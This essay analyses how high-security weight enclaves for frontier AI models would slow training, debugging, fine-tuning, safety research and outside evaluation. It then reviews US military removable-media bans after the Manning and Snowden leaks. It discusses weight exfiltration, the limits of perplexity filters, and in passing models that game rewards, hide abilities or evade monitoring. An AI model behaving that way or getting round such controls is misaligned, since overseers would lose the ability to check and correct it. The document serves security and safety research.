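Labs have ordinary reasons to move checkpoints. A second site might take over a training run after a failure, or a safety team elsewhere might need its own copy to modify. Under the SL5 draft, these transfers go by encrypted drive, and they may become routine. If a courier carried 2 TB once a day, that would be about 730 times the daily allowance in the first column, and nearly all the data leaving the enclave would bypass the hardware cap.

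Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into a small version of this problem when testing bandwidth caps meant to let an AI company prove to outsiders that it was not training a large model. Their cap of 1 MB per second allowed ordinary use of a model, but loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. They suggest measuring traffic over a longer period, making an exception for rare bursts, or passing the weights through a trusted server that checks them first. A weight enclave would be left with the last two options, because a limit averaged over a longer period would let a stolen checkpoint out if it were loose enough to let a legitimate one out promptly.

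Training one model across several enclaves is harder still. In standard training, each group of machines works on different data and then shares its gradients with the others, and there is one gradient for every weight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a single round of gradients for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is about 1.34 TB, and that a training step takes on the order of 10 seconds. For the trillion-parameter model in the example, a round at two bytes per gradient would be 2 TB, so one training step would take about two years at 32 kB per second.

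Engineers have found ways to share updates less often. With DiLoCo, the best-known method, each site trains by itself for a few hundred steps before combining its changes with the others'. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it on an eight-billion-parameter model spread over two machines that synchronized every 500 steps. Traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB.

A hundredfold saving is not nearly enough here. Each synchronization still involves an update for every weight, so the data is about as large as the model, and sending it takes roughly the whole protected period. Even if engineers could compress each weight's update to one bit, one exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take more than six weeks.

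Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked, may be easier to divide between sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that it involves a lot of running the model and relatively little conventional training, so sites might exchange updates less often. The SL5 draft gives a speculative example of a reinforcement learning run in which couriers synchronize the sites once a day. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model. A lab can avoid the problem by keeping each training run in one building, if it can find one with enough power and chips.

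### How much a model writes in its lifetime

Whether a limit is practical for a whole company depends on how much text its best model produces before a better one replaces it. If that text totals 100 times the size of the weights, any limit that lets all the text out would also let the weights out in 1% of the model's working life.

Greenblatt argued that the lifetime output of a lab's most capable model would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, and might well be similar in size. A company that expects to run a model on far more text than it used for training would usually do better to spend more on training and get a better model. The Chinchilla scaling laws, an influential set of findings, suggest about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. Also, most of the tokens a model handles are input, which does not have to be sent out.

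That range is uncomfortably wide, because a limit is practical if a model's output is about the same size as its weights and nearly useless if the output is a thousand times larger. Greenblatt was "quite uncertain" about the ratio and said that labs had private information that would give a better estimate. The argument is also weaker for cheaper models, which companies train to be inexpensive to run at high volume.

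In a post, Greenblatt imagines a GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the eight billion people on Earth. The books would total 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, they would fill 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. At one bit per token, the books would be as large as the model's weights, and at four bytes per token they would fill 3,200 TB, 32 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger tested compression on small models and got below one bit per token, but he thought reaching 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

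Rinberg's post based its estimate on actual traffic and reached a less favorable result. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reported handling about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumed that up to half of these were output and that OpenAI produced about four times as much as OpenRouter handled, or roughly 1 TB of text a day. If the model is also 1 TB, a limit that allowed all this text out would delay a thief by one day. The commenter who gave higher figures for model sizes also estimated 1 to 10 TB of output per data center per day, which leaves the ratio about the same.

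Both calculations include service to the public, which the SL5 draft rules out for covered models. Removing customers should greatly improve the ratio, at least at first, but thousands of research agents could use up much of the bandwidth this frees.

Greenblatt guessed that the proposal had about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could steal the weights without defeating the data center's physical security, and that compressing text and restricting uploads had about a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defense. Greenblatt had spent 30 to 50 hours on the subject and was not a security expert. Both estimates were for a company serving customers, which is a harder case than a lab that keeps its best model to itself.

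### Compressing the text

The main proposal for fitting more output within the limit is to compress the model's answers using a weaker model whose loss the lab could accept. One copy of the weaker model runs inside the enclave and an identical copy runs outside.

As the strong model writes, the weak one estimates the probability of each possible next token. Arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂(*p*) bits to encode a token to which the weak model gave probability *p*. That is about 0.014 bits for a token with a probability of 99%, one bit at 50%, and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. The copy of the weak model outside makes the same estimates and uses them to decode the bits into the exact text.

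Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, compressed real conversations between people and chatbots. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18% of its original size. With an adapter trained on the conversation's topic, such as programming or fiction, the model reduced it to 9%. When software chose the adapter from the user's question alone, the figure was 10%.

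The 9% is relative to a baseline of roughly two bytes per token, so it equals about 1.4 bits per token. If evaluation transcripts compressed as well as chatbot conversations, the 2 GB set would shrink to 90 MB and leave in 47 minutes instead of 18 hours. The limit could then support about 3,500 agents instead of 160, so compression might remove most of the problem for text.

This is difficult in practice because the lab has to run a second model over everything, on both sides of the boundary, and the two copies must produce identical estimates. Rinberg and colleagues note that tiny rounding differences in AI software often prevent this. The gain in security would also shrink if researchers found better ways to compress weights.

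Greenblatt suggested going further by training the strong model to write text that the weak one can easily predict. This would save bandwidth but change the behavior that some researchers are trying to study.

Other methods compress text further by not preserving its exact wording. Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition math problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewrites to between 3% and 4% of the size of the original text. In their most extreme method, a small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A stronger model, Claude Opus, replies with ten bits instead of text, and Haiku revises its draft.

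On the easier tests, the method fixed 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right. On the harder ones, it fixed 7% to 38%. But some of the improvement did not come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did about as well on most of the easier tests and slightly better on one of the harder ones. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it could not do in real use. Rinberg's post says the method is not ready for production.

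Even a perfected version would be of little use for evaluations. The output is Haiku's answer, improved by hints from Opus, so a researcher studying Opus's behavior would be reading the wrong model's work. Brief rewrites have a similar flaw, since they may drop an odd remark or suspicious step that made the transcript worth reading. These methods suit people who want a problem solved and don't mind which model wrote the solution.

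*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), a post on Adam Karvonen's website, proposes checking the content of outgoing data as well as its quantity. A small, secret language model would test whether the data reads like ordinary language, which weights do not. In the comments on his own post, Greenblatt objected that well-compressed text also looks random, so the filter would have to come before compression, and argued that compression alone was better. The filter would also be a problem for researchers, because activations do not read like language either. The filter post allows for some unfiltered traffic, such as 1 GB a day, but the activation file would take 33 days to transfer at that rate.

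A lab that compresses its text can either keep the same limit and give researchers more room, or lower the limit and make theft slower. Rinberg's post takes the second option, so its one day of protection becomes five with basic compression, ten with adapters and 20 with brief rewrites. If the lab in the worked example compressed its text tenfold and lowered its limit to match, people who work with text would notice no difference, but sending out the activation file would take 120 days instead of 12.

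## Research that needs quick changes or wide access

A one-line change to a program is only a few dozen bytes, so an outbound limit never delays it. But under the SL5 draft, the changed program has to pass testing and get a new signature before it can run in a weight enclave. For people who work by trial and error, that wait can matter more than any limit on data.

### Debugging a training run

Engineers often change a model's training code in the middle of training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents over three months in language model training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In 9,582 of them, or 17.3%, engineers had restarted a job on purpose to change its code or data. These figures cover about 778,000 jobs of all sizes, but the biggest runs needed changes too. A month-long run of a model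 with more than 200 billion parameters had 31 such restarts, about one a day, and another 14 incidents that ended with a return to older code. By the end of the run, the changes had made the training code use the chips 1.58 times as efficiently as at the start.

Suppose that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, jumps partway through a run. Monitoring software raises an alert. An engineer opens a command line on the cluster, reads the logs and checks what each process is doing. The engineer then prints a few of the model's internal values, which suggest that a bad batch of data caused the jump. The engineer goes back to a checkpoint from before the jump, adds a line of code to skip that batch and restarts. At ByteDance, it takes about a minute to resume training after a code change. If the loss jumps again, the engineer tries something else. According to *BootSeer*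 (2025), a study of slow starts in large training jobs, restarting several times from a checkpoint is a normal way to debug an unexplained rise in loss.

If the model is covered, the engineer can't open a command line in the enclave. The alert still works, because the loss is a single number and easily fits within the outbound limit. Any diagnostic tools that the lab has already tested and signed also work, and these could do a lot. For example, ByteDance has a tool that automatically records what every process is doing when a job hangs, compares the records and removes the group of machines that looks different from the rest. But if the engineer wants to see a value that nobody thought to record, someone has to write a new program.

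Suppose the engineer needs to ask three such questions and try three fixes. With a command line on an ordinary cluster, none of this has to cross a security boundary or wait for a signature. Under the draft, six programs have to go into the enclave and six results have to come out, which makes 12 crossings and six rounds of testing and signing. At two hours per round, the engineer waits 12 hours, or one and a half working days. If the lab counts restarting a covered model's training as a sensitive operation, each of the three restarts also needs two-person approval.

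The two-hour figure is an assumption, because Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how long testing and signing would take. They might take minutes at a lab with good automated tests, or days at one where people read every line. The draft calls for testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model", which suggests a time closer to days.

Requiring approval would not delay some changes much. Older code that engineers go back to has already run, so it would probably still have a valid signature in an enclave. Many improvements can also wait. ByteDance holds its less urgent changes until the next time a run fails, or for up to 24 hours by default, and a two-hour approval would fit into that window.

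Waiting for approval wastes the most chip time when a bug is urgent, because continuing to train is pointless and the chips sit idle until someone approves the fix. If all 31 restarts in the month-long run had been urgent and each had taken two hours to approve, the chips would have been idle for 62 hours, or almost 9% of the month. By comparison, ByteDance's system at its best lost about 3% of training time to all interruptions combined.

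### Attempts per week

If one attempt takes *t* hours and its approval takes *a* hours, someone who works 40 hours a week and waits for each result before trying again can make

attempts per week = 40 / (*t* + *a*)

| Time per attempt | No approval | Two-hour approval | Eight-hour approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (a fast AI agent) | 480 | 19 | 5 |
| 30 minutes (a quick fix) | 80 | 16 | 5 |
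| 2 hours (a short test run) | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 hours (a longer test run) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |

A two-hour wait for approval reduces the number of attempts by four fifths for the person making quick fixes, but by only one fifth for the person doing eight-hour runs. It also removes almost all of the agent's advantage, because agents can work through the night but the people who approve their code presumably won't.

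Researchers can recover some of the attempts they lose to approval delays by submitting several changes together. Suppose a 30-minute attempt consists of 10 minutes of coding and 20 minutes of running. An engineer who writes five variants, waits two hours for them to be approved as a batch and runs them side by side needs three hours and ten minutes per batch, which allows about 63 attempts a week instead of 16. This is easy to do when comparing five learning rates (how strongly each training step changes the weights), but usually not when looking for a bug, because the engineer needs one result to decide what to try next.

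Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes a search of this kind in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Its team was training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 384 chips, and within hours training slowed sharply. The team suspected the storage system and moved the data onto each machine's own disks, but the slowdowns continued. They reproduced the problem on one machine and found it shrank when they planned a shorter run, which led them to a fault in the code that feeds data to the model. They replaced that code, but the training loss became noisier, so they reshuffled the data.

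After two days of smooth training, the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had done at the same stage. The team trained another model with and without tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's layers across chips, and found that every chip was using the same random seed to set its initial weights. They fixed the problem with a few lines of code within a day of noticing it, but had to restart a run that had already processed a trillion tokens.

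The team could not have submitted all of these changes together, because most of them depended on what the previous one had revealed. If each change had needed a two-hour approval, the team would probably have taken more than a day to find the final bug, with the faulty run either continuing or paused in the meantime.

Hugging Face also ran more than 100 smaller experiments for the project. Together with debugging, these experiments used more than half as much computing time as the main run. The company says iteration speed is what consistently sets successful training teams apart. This is an opinion, but it comes from people who have trained many models, and it suggests a lab would take the numbers in the table seriously.

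Better numbers may come from the SL5 Task Force. According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page recruiting researchers for the mentoring program MATS, the task force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. The page lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" under an air gap as a possible project.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a covered model also has to happen in an enclave. It tends to involve many short runs, and *BootSeer* lists experiments with different post-training strategies among the ordinary reasons companies stop and restart jobs.

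How much the rules would slow this work depends on what counts as code. A lab could sign one fine-tuning program and let researchers change the learning rate or the training examples without a new signature, so they could run dozens of variants on a single approval. Changing how the program scores the model's answers would be harder, because the scoring is code. If a model has learned to game its rewards, for example, engineers may need to rewrite the scoring several times before it works.

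The draft does not define the line between changing settings and writing new code. Some settings files can work as small programs, and a team in a hurry would have a reason to put more and more into them. Requiring a signature for every setting would avoid that problem but make fine-tuning as slow as debugging.

### Bringing in software and data

AI researchers constantly install other people's software, and each package usually depends on several more. On an ordinary network, one command installs them all. Thiergart and colleagues would screen every package in the staging area, along with configuration files, prompts, test data, images, audio and video. They suggest stricter thresholds for training data and for code that runs the lab's infrastructure. A package used in an enclave would then also have to be tested and signed, like any other code there.

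If the package needs another one that the researcher forgot, the process starts again. Three forgotten packages, discovered one after another at two hours each, would use up most of a working day.

Large datasets create a different kind of delay. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which would be 11 billion documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged one document in 100,000 would produce 110,000 false alarms, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about 46 working weeks to review them. Thiergart and colleagues let a lab review a sample of the flagged data instead, as long as the sample is large enough to check that the filter works. A lab also imports a dataset of that size much less often than it installs software.

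Safety researchers have a more awkward problem: they need the material the screening is meant to catch. To test a model's defenses, they use collections of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), poisoned data and other attacks on AI systems. A good filter would stop every new set of jailbreak prompts until a person cleared it, a delay that a researcher studying arithmetic wouldn't face.

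Labs have good reasons to import software slowly. A state that couldn't steal a model might try to sabotage it instead, and an air gap doesn't protect against a malicious package that the lab itself brings in. Careful testing also helps the research. Hugging Face advises testing every change, including a "seemingly innocent library upgrade", and warns that teams can spend days investigating a drop in performance that an unrelated update caused. A good team would already do some of what the draft requires, though probably on its own schedule.

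RAND's 2024 report suggests going further at level 5 and using only software developed by the lab or an extremely reliable supplier. That would remove many imports, but the lab would have to write its own versions of popular tools. Fewer people would use those versions, so flaws might go unnoticed for longer.

### Outside evaluators

METR, an American non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test AI models independently of the companies that make them. Outside evaluators usually do much of their work remotely, by sending requests to a model on the company's servers. An air gap rules this out for covered models. Yet the draft assumes labs will keep these models for internal use, so evaluators may be the only people outside the company who examine them.

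They could visit the lab. Once they had access to a terminal on the SL5 Network, they could send prompts to the model without a new signature each time. But they would need an escort at all times, the lab would log everything they did, and they couldn't hold video calls with colleagues back home. Their test software would have to go through the staging area, where attack prompts might set off the filter.

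Some tests need more than prompts. Evaluators may want to fine-tune a model to find out whether it is hiding an ability, or study its internals to see whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Both require running code in the enclave, so the company being evaluated would have to test and sign the evaluators' code. This would delay the tests and let the company see in advance what the evaluators were looking for.

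Evaluators would also have difficulty taking their results off site. Thiergart and colleagues count a covered model's outputs among the assets a lab must protect, because a rival could use them to train an imitation or work out how the model was made. An evaluator who wanted to study 10,000 transcripts at their own office would have to ask the lab to release protected data, even if the file fit within the outbound limit.

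Vetting is another obstacle, particularly for the UK institute. The draft's clearances rely on long background disclosures and, at the upper levels, interviews with applicants and their references. Thiergart and colleagues list the screening of non-US citizens and international offices as an open question. Evaluators may also have to accept a clearance's conditions, which at the highest level include restrictions on later employment. Someone whose job is to judge AI companies impartially might reasonably refuse those conditions.

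The simplest alternative is for the lab's staff to run the tests and send the evaluators a summary. This would protect the model well and cause little delay, but it would make the evaluation much less independent. Evaluators would have to trust the lab to run the tests properly and could not follow up on a strange answer themselves.

### Would safety research suffer more?

These rules would slow both safety research and work on making models more capable, but safety research could suffer more. Nobody has a reliable theory of how highly capable models behave, so safety researchers rely heavily on experiments with the best model available. They test how it responds to different training methods, or look for ways it could escape their monitoring. Many people need access to the model for these unusual experiments, and each additional person or experiment makes the weights easier to steal.

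Researchers under strict security would face several kinds of friction:

- They would wait for permission to run experiments and use new tools, or for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm.
- They could not run some experiments at all, especially those that export a lot of data about a model's internals.
- They might have to do without help from the newest model if the lab did not yet trust it.
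- They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams.
- They might enjoy the work less, and a company that had moved fast because its staff believed in the mission could lose some of that drive.

The third point matters less under the SL5 draft, which is meant for labs that use their covered models for research. The other points apply to nearly everyone at the lab.

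Safety research stands out mainly because it is harder to do on smaller substitute models. People working on capabilities already test many ideas on small models. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but Hugging Face notes that its developers ran some experiments on a version with three billion. But a researcher can't learn whether the lab's best model deceives its users by studying a small model that isn't capable of deceiving them. The jailbreak filter and the limits on outside evaluators also mostly affect safety work.

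On the other hand, the largest training runs are capabilities work, and slow debugging would mostly hurt those runs. Nobody has measured whether strict rules would slow safety research or capabilities work more. Even if safety research were slowed more, weak security would not be a good choice, because a thief could remove any safeguards that researchers had trained into the model.

### Working outside the enclave

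Much of this research could arguably happen on the wider SL5 Network instead, where researchers could fine-tune, take apart and debug less sensitive models as they do now.

Hugging Face's experience supports this. Its team first noticed the faults in the full training run but reproduced the slowdowns on one machine and confirmed the seed bug with a smaller model. A lab engineer could likewise reproduce a fault outside the enclave, debug it interactively and send in one signed fix. In the hypothetical session with three questions and three fixes, this would reduce the crossings from 12 to two.

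Small-scale tests don't help when a fault appears only at full scale. Wan and colleagues warn that such tests can miss some errors in training code, and that some problems come from the hardware. In one case, ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find chips that were making calculation errors that triggered no warning. If those chips were in an enclave, the tests would have to run there too. The lab could sign standard tests in advance, but engineers would still need new code for an unfamiliar fault.

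Small models are also more useful for ruling ideas out than for confirming them. Hugging Face found that a change that hurts a small model will almost certainly hurt a large one, while a change that helps needs more testing. The same caution seems sensible for safety methods. If a monitoring system can't catch a weak model misbehaving, researchers can discard the system without entering the enclave. If it can, they still have to test it on the covered model, which may be better at hiding what it does.

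The reply helps outside evaluators very little. They can test a less sensitive model on the wider network, but the public won't learn from the result how dangerous the covered model is.

The wider network isn't open to everyone either. All its terminals are in secure rooms, where the draft's escort rule also applies. Read literally, that rule requires every researcher to have either the top clearance or an escort, even to work on a small model. A lab with hundreds of researchers would have to either clear most of them, which would weaken the clearance, or relax the rule for rooms without enclave equipment.

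The wider network's usefulness will also depend on where the lab sets the threshold for covered models. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, researchers outside the enclave will work with models that fall further behind the best. If the lab moves older models out of the enclave as newer ones overtake them, the gap could stay at perhaps a generation. But the older models would then have weaker protection, and a thief might still want them.

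The table gives each task a rough rating, including those limited mainly by data volume. "Severe" means the rules would prevent the work or force people to do it very differently, "moderate" means they would slow it noticeably, and "mild" means most researchers could adapt. The ratings are for a lab that applies the SL5 draft as written.

| Task | Type of obstruction | Severity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
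| Training one model across several enclaves | Volume | Severe | Updates are about as large as the weights |
| Exploring a covered model's internals | Volume and delay | Severe | The data can't leave, and each new question needs signed code |
| Debugging a covered model's training run | Delay | Severe for urgent or unfamiliar faults, otherwise moderate | Each attempt depends on the last, and chips may sit idle |
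| Independent outside evaluation | Access and delay | Severe | No remote access, and the lab controls code and results |
| Safety experiments that need the best model | Access and delay | Moderate to severe | Smaller models are often poor substitutes |
| Fine-tuning with new scoring code | Delay | Moderate | Each version needs testing and a signature |
| Importing jailbreaks and other attack data | Delay | Moderate | The filter is meant to stop them |
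| Installing outside software | Delay | Moderate | Screening, then signing for enclave use |
| Moving checkpoints between sites | Volume | Moderate | They have to travel on encrypted drives |
| Studying evaluation transcripts inside the lab | Volume | Mild to moderate | Sampling and compression help |
| Fine-tuning with new settings only | Delay | Mild | One approval could cover many runs |
| Experiments on small models | Access | Mild, if researchers can get clearance | No internet, and entry to secure rooms |

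## What happened when the US military restricted removable media

Under the SL5 draft, checkpoints and other large files would leave a weight enclave on encrypted drives. The US Defense Department has spent almost two decades trying to control the same route out of its Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), which carries information classified as Secret. It banned removable media, relaxed the ban, and then imposed a different one after a very large leak.

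SIPRNet works like a private internet. In 2011 it connected about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), which the Defense Department's chief information officer and a senior intelligence official wrote for a Senate hearing. Every user needed a Secret clearance, and encryption kept the traffic separate from other networks. But people still had to move data from SIPRNet to allies' networks and to weapons, and many did it by carrying a disc or a drive.

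### The 2008 ban on flash drives

In 2008 a foreign intelligence agency put malicious code on a flash drive, and the code got onto a network run by US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* quotes William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, as writing that the code spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems.

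On November 14, 2008, Strategic Command, which was then responsible for defending military networks, temporarily banned thumb drives and all other removable storage (Nextgov, *Defense bans use of removable storage devices*, 2008). The ban applied to both SIPRNet and the main unclassified network, and at first it included CDs (Shachtman, *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives*, 2008).

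By the following April, at least one base was telling people to use CDs. *Thumbs down to thumb drives* (DeCicco, 2009) describes an order at Travis Air Force Base in California that banned flash drives, phones, cameras and iPods from its computers with no exceptions. In the meantime, staff were to use "spinning media", meaning CDs and portable hard drives, because the kind of worm the base was worried about could not spread as easily on them. This was sensible advice for keeping malware out, but a CD would work just as well as a flash drive for someone who wanted to take files away.

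Strategic Command eased the ban on February 12, 2010, after about 15 months. Drives could be used only for mission-essential work, they had to be government property, and each service or command had to appoint someone to approve their use (Garamone, 2010, *Military Eases Thumb Drive, Flash Media Bans*). Units in Afghanistan and Iraq would get the first kits of scanning equipment.

Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, Strategic Command's deputy commander, expected some commanders to turn down the offer because their people had already "trained themselves" to move data in other ways. The Army and Air Force both kept their own bans for the time being (U.S. Army, *Ban on USB devices in Army remains for now*; Hoggatt, 2010, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*). The relaxation therefore changed nothing right away for many users.

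### The CDs that went to WikiLeaks

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of files from SIPRNet and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. At the Senate hearing in March 2011, Senator Scott Brown assumed that Manning had used a thumb drive. Ferguson corrected him, saying that Manning had used a CD and that "oddly enough, the thumb drives have been shut off for some time" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, hearing transcript, 2012).

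The ban had closed the route malware had used to get in, but left open another way for documents to get out. Ferguson told the senators that many agencies in the United States had blocked access to such ports for a decade or more, but that the military in Iraq had accepted the risk so that people could move information quickly between networks. Manning was one of many people allowed to do this. By the definitions used for weight enclaves, the leak was theft through a permitted route and did not depend on a workaround.

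Monitoring might have caught the leak. The department had started installing software called the Host Based Security System in 2008, and about 40% of its systems in the continental United States had it by the time of the leak. The software was not available in Iraq, where Ferguson said the computers were "cobbled together" from many different systems that each needed their own approach. He also said the department had worried mostly about outside intruders.

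Lax habits in Manning's unit may also have helped. eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* reports that analysts there routinely loaded music, films and games onto SIPRNet computers, so the disc that Manning reportedly labeled "Lady Gaga" would not have stood out.

### The order to disable writing

WikiLeaks published its first batch of documents, on the war in Afghanistan, in late July 2010. On August 12, the defense secretary commissioned two internal studies. Takai and Ferguson reported that these studies found an "over-reliance on removable electronic storage media" among units deployed abroad, and only a limited ability to notice unusual behavior on classified networks.

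The studies recommended stopping people from removing large amounts of data from SIPRNet. They found that the effect on operations would be acceptable only if a small number of computers could still write to removable media under strict controls, so the plan included exceptions before the rule took effect.

US Cyber Command issued the order on November 27, 2010, four months after the first release. It required every organization to disable writing to removable media on all its SIPRNet machines by default. Routine backups could continue.

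In the Air Force's version of the order, issued on December 3, Major General Richard Webber told airmen to stop using removable media on SIPRNet immediately or risk a court-martial, according to *Military Bans Disks, Threatens Courts-Martial to Stop New Leaks* (Shachtman, 2010). Webber conceded that users would have difficulty transferring data and that this could delay missions. "They were asking us to build homes before," one military source told Shachtman. "Now they're taking away our hammers." The source said classified computers were often offline or on slow connections, so a disc was the easiest way to move a file.

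*Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010), a notice from the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency to the offices whose computers it managed, shows how the agency handled exceptions. The agency disabled writing to removable media on all its SIPRNet systems on December 8. An office that wanted an exception had to send a request through a customer liaison, name the people and computers involved, and explain the mission that required it. Only the agency's executive director could approve requests, on a case-by-case basis. Anyone with a critical need after hours could phone the help desk.

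Tying approval to named people and machines makes it harder for a whole office to use one person's exception. A single approver makes decisions more consistent but could create a queue. The notice sets no time limit for a decision and no expiry date for an exception, and the agency did not publish how many requests it received or refused.

Contractors had more paperwork. Under the Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, a company first had to suspend all transfers from SIPRNet. It then needed a letter from its government customer accepting the risk and authorizing particular employees to write files, and a new letter whenever another employee needed to do so. For each transfer, the company had to log the time, the document's subject, type and size, who wanted it, who copied it and which computer they used. An inspector can check these details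 only for transfers that someone chose to log.

### What the 12% measures

By March 2011 the department had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. Those 12% kept the ability "for operational reasons", and Takai told the Senate committee that they were largely in deployed areas.

She and Ferguson did not give the total number of machines in their prepared statement or spoken testimony. A *Federal Times* article, preserved on the website Vulners, put the total at "some 220,000 computers". If that is right, about 26,400 machines could still write to removable media, an average of 13 for each of SIPRNet's 2,000 locations, or one for every 15 to 19 users.

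The 12% is a share of computers, so it doesn't measure how many files people moved, how many people had permission to move them, or how often anyone broke the rules. One shared machine at a headquarters might produce hundreds of discs a week, while another might sit unused. The amount of data leaving SIPRNet could have fallen by much more than 88% if most of the earlier copying had been for convenience, or hardly at all if everyone took their files to the machines that could still copy them.

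The 12% figure also does not show that the rule was eroding. The studies had recommended leaving some machines able to write, and the figure dates from about three and a half months after the order. Only a series of figures over several years would show whether exceptions were spreading.

Computerwoche's *Senators question how WikiLeaks breach happened* reported that 12% of computers in combat zones could still write to removable media, but Takai's figure covered all of SIPRNet. Because the exceptions were concentrated in deployed areas, the share there was probably well above 12%. Those areas were also where the studies had found the over-reliance and where Manning had worked.

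Takai and Ferguson described two main controls on these machines. One was to use designated kiosks, shared computers set aside for transfers, where each transfer required two people. They offered this as an example, so some of the machines may not have been kiosks. The other was the Host Based Security System, which could report every write in real time, as well as every unauthorized attempt.

The monitoring worked only on computers with the software installed, and the department did not expect to finish installing it on SIPRNet until June 2011. On computers without it, technicians disabled writing by removing the CD-burning software, taking out the drives or changing the settings. These methods stop most people from copying files, but don't alert anyone monitoring the network remotely. Since the software had been missing in Iraq the year before, some of the machines with permission to write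 may have been among the last to get it.

Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether the new controls would slow military operations. Ferguson replied that with kiosks and the two-person rule, "we can still move at the same speed". He gave no measurements, and Webber had warned of delays three months earlier. Both could be right, since a headquarters with a kiosk nearby would lose much less time than a small outpost without one.

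In written answers after the hearing, Takai and Ferguson said that the department was now monitoring SIPRNet and could report certain unusual behavior. Corin Stone, from the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, wrote that across the government, several agencies were still developing their monitoring while others "still lag behind", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012).

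### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, had its own leak two years later. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from its systems. The NSA responded with 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

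Congress asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The resulting review, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covers seven measures that the auditors considered especially important for security. They visited four sites, which they did not choose at random. The Pentagon later declassified the review with many passages blacked out, and FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported its findings.

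| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Set up tiers of access for system administrators | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done, and the NSA removed access from some who did not need it |
| Require two people to enter data centers and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Require a two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, but not for all high-risk users |
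| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | The number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | The number rose |

Data transfer agents are people with permission to use removable media to move data on or off a system. Before the leak, the NSA did not know how many it had. It kept a list of them by hand, and the file became corrupted in the months before the leak. Afterward, officials produced an estimate but admitted they could not support it.

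In January 2014 the NSA made everyone who wanted this permission apply for it again, which is a good way to remove exceptions that people no longer need. But by March the agency had counted the applications, found fewer than its earlier estimate, and marked the measure complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected that this number should have been the starting point for a reduction. The number of approved agents kept rising over the next 12 months.

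The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the real aim had been to overhaul the process and vet everyone properly. That would be a worthwhile improvement even if the total went up, and the auditors did not show that the new agents lacked a good reason for their access. The published version also omits the numbers, so the increase could be slight or enormous. Still, the review shows that the NSA, a well-funded agency under pressure from Congress after a famous leak, reported success at reducing exceptions while it was approving more of them.

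The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy with clear measures of completion. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently, that its work changed daily with world events, and that no set of controls could eliminate the risk from insiders. It considered its progress "a good news story". The auditors accepted that the situation had been fluid, but did not change their findings.

### The rule 15 years later

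Cyber Command's rule stayed in place after the emergency that prompted it. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department inspection checklist dated December 2025, still requires inspectors to confirm that SIPRNet machines cannot write to removable media by default, that an official has approved each person who may transfer data, and that the security manager keeps a list of those people. The checklist exempts urgent, short-term tactical operations where fixed facilities are not yet available.

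People were still carrying discs between networks, too. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the military's networks, announced that it had approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services. The service moves data between the unclassified and classified versions of a platform where military programmers build and test software. For years, this had often required "cumbersome 'sneaker-net' processes like manual CD burning", according to Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*. (A sneaker-net is a person walking from one computer to another with a disc.)

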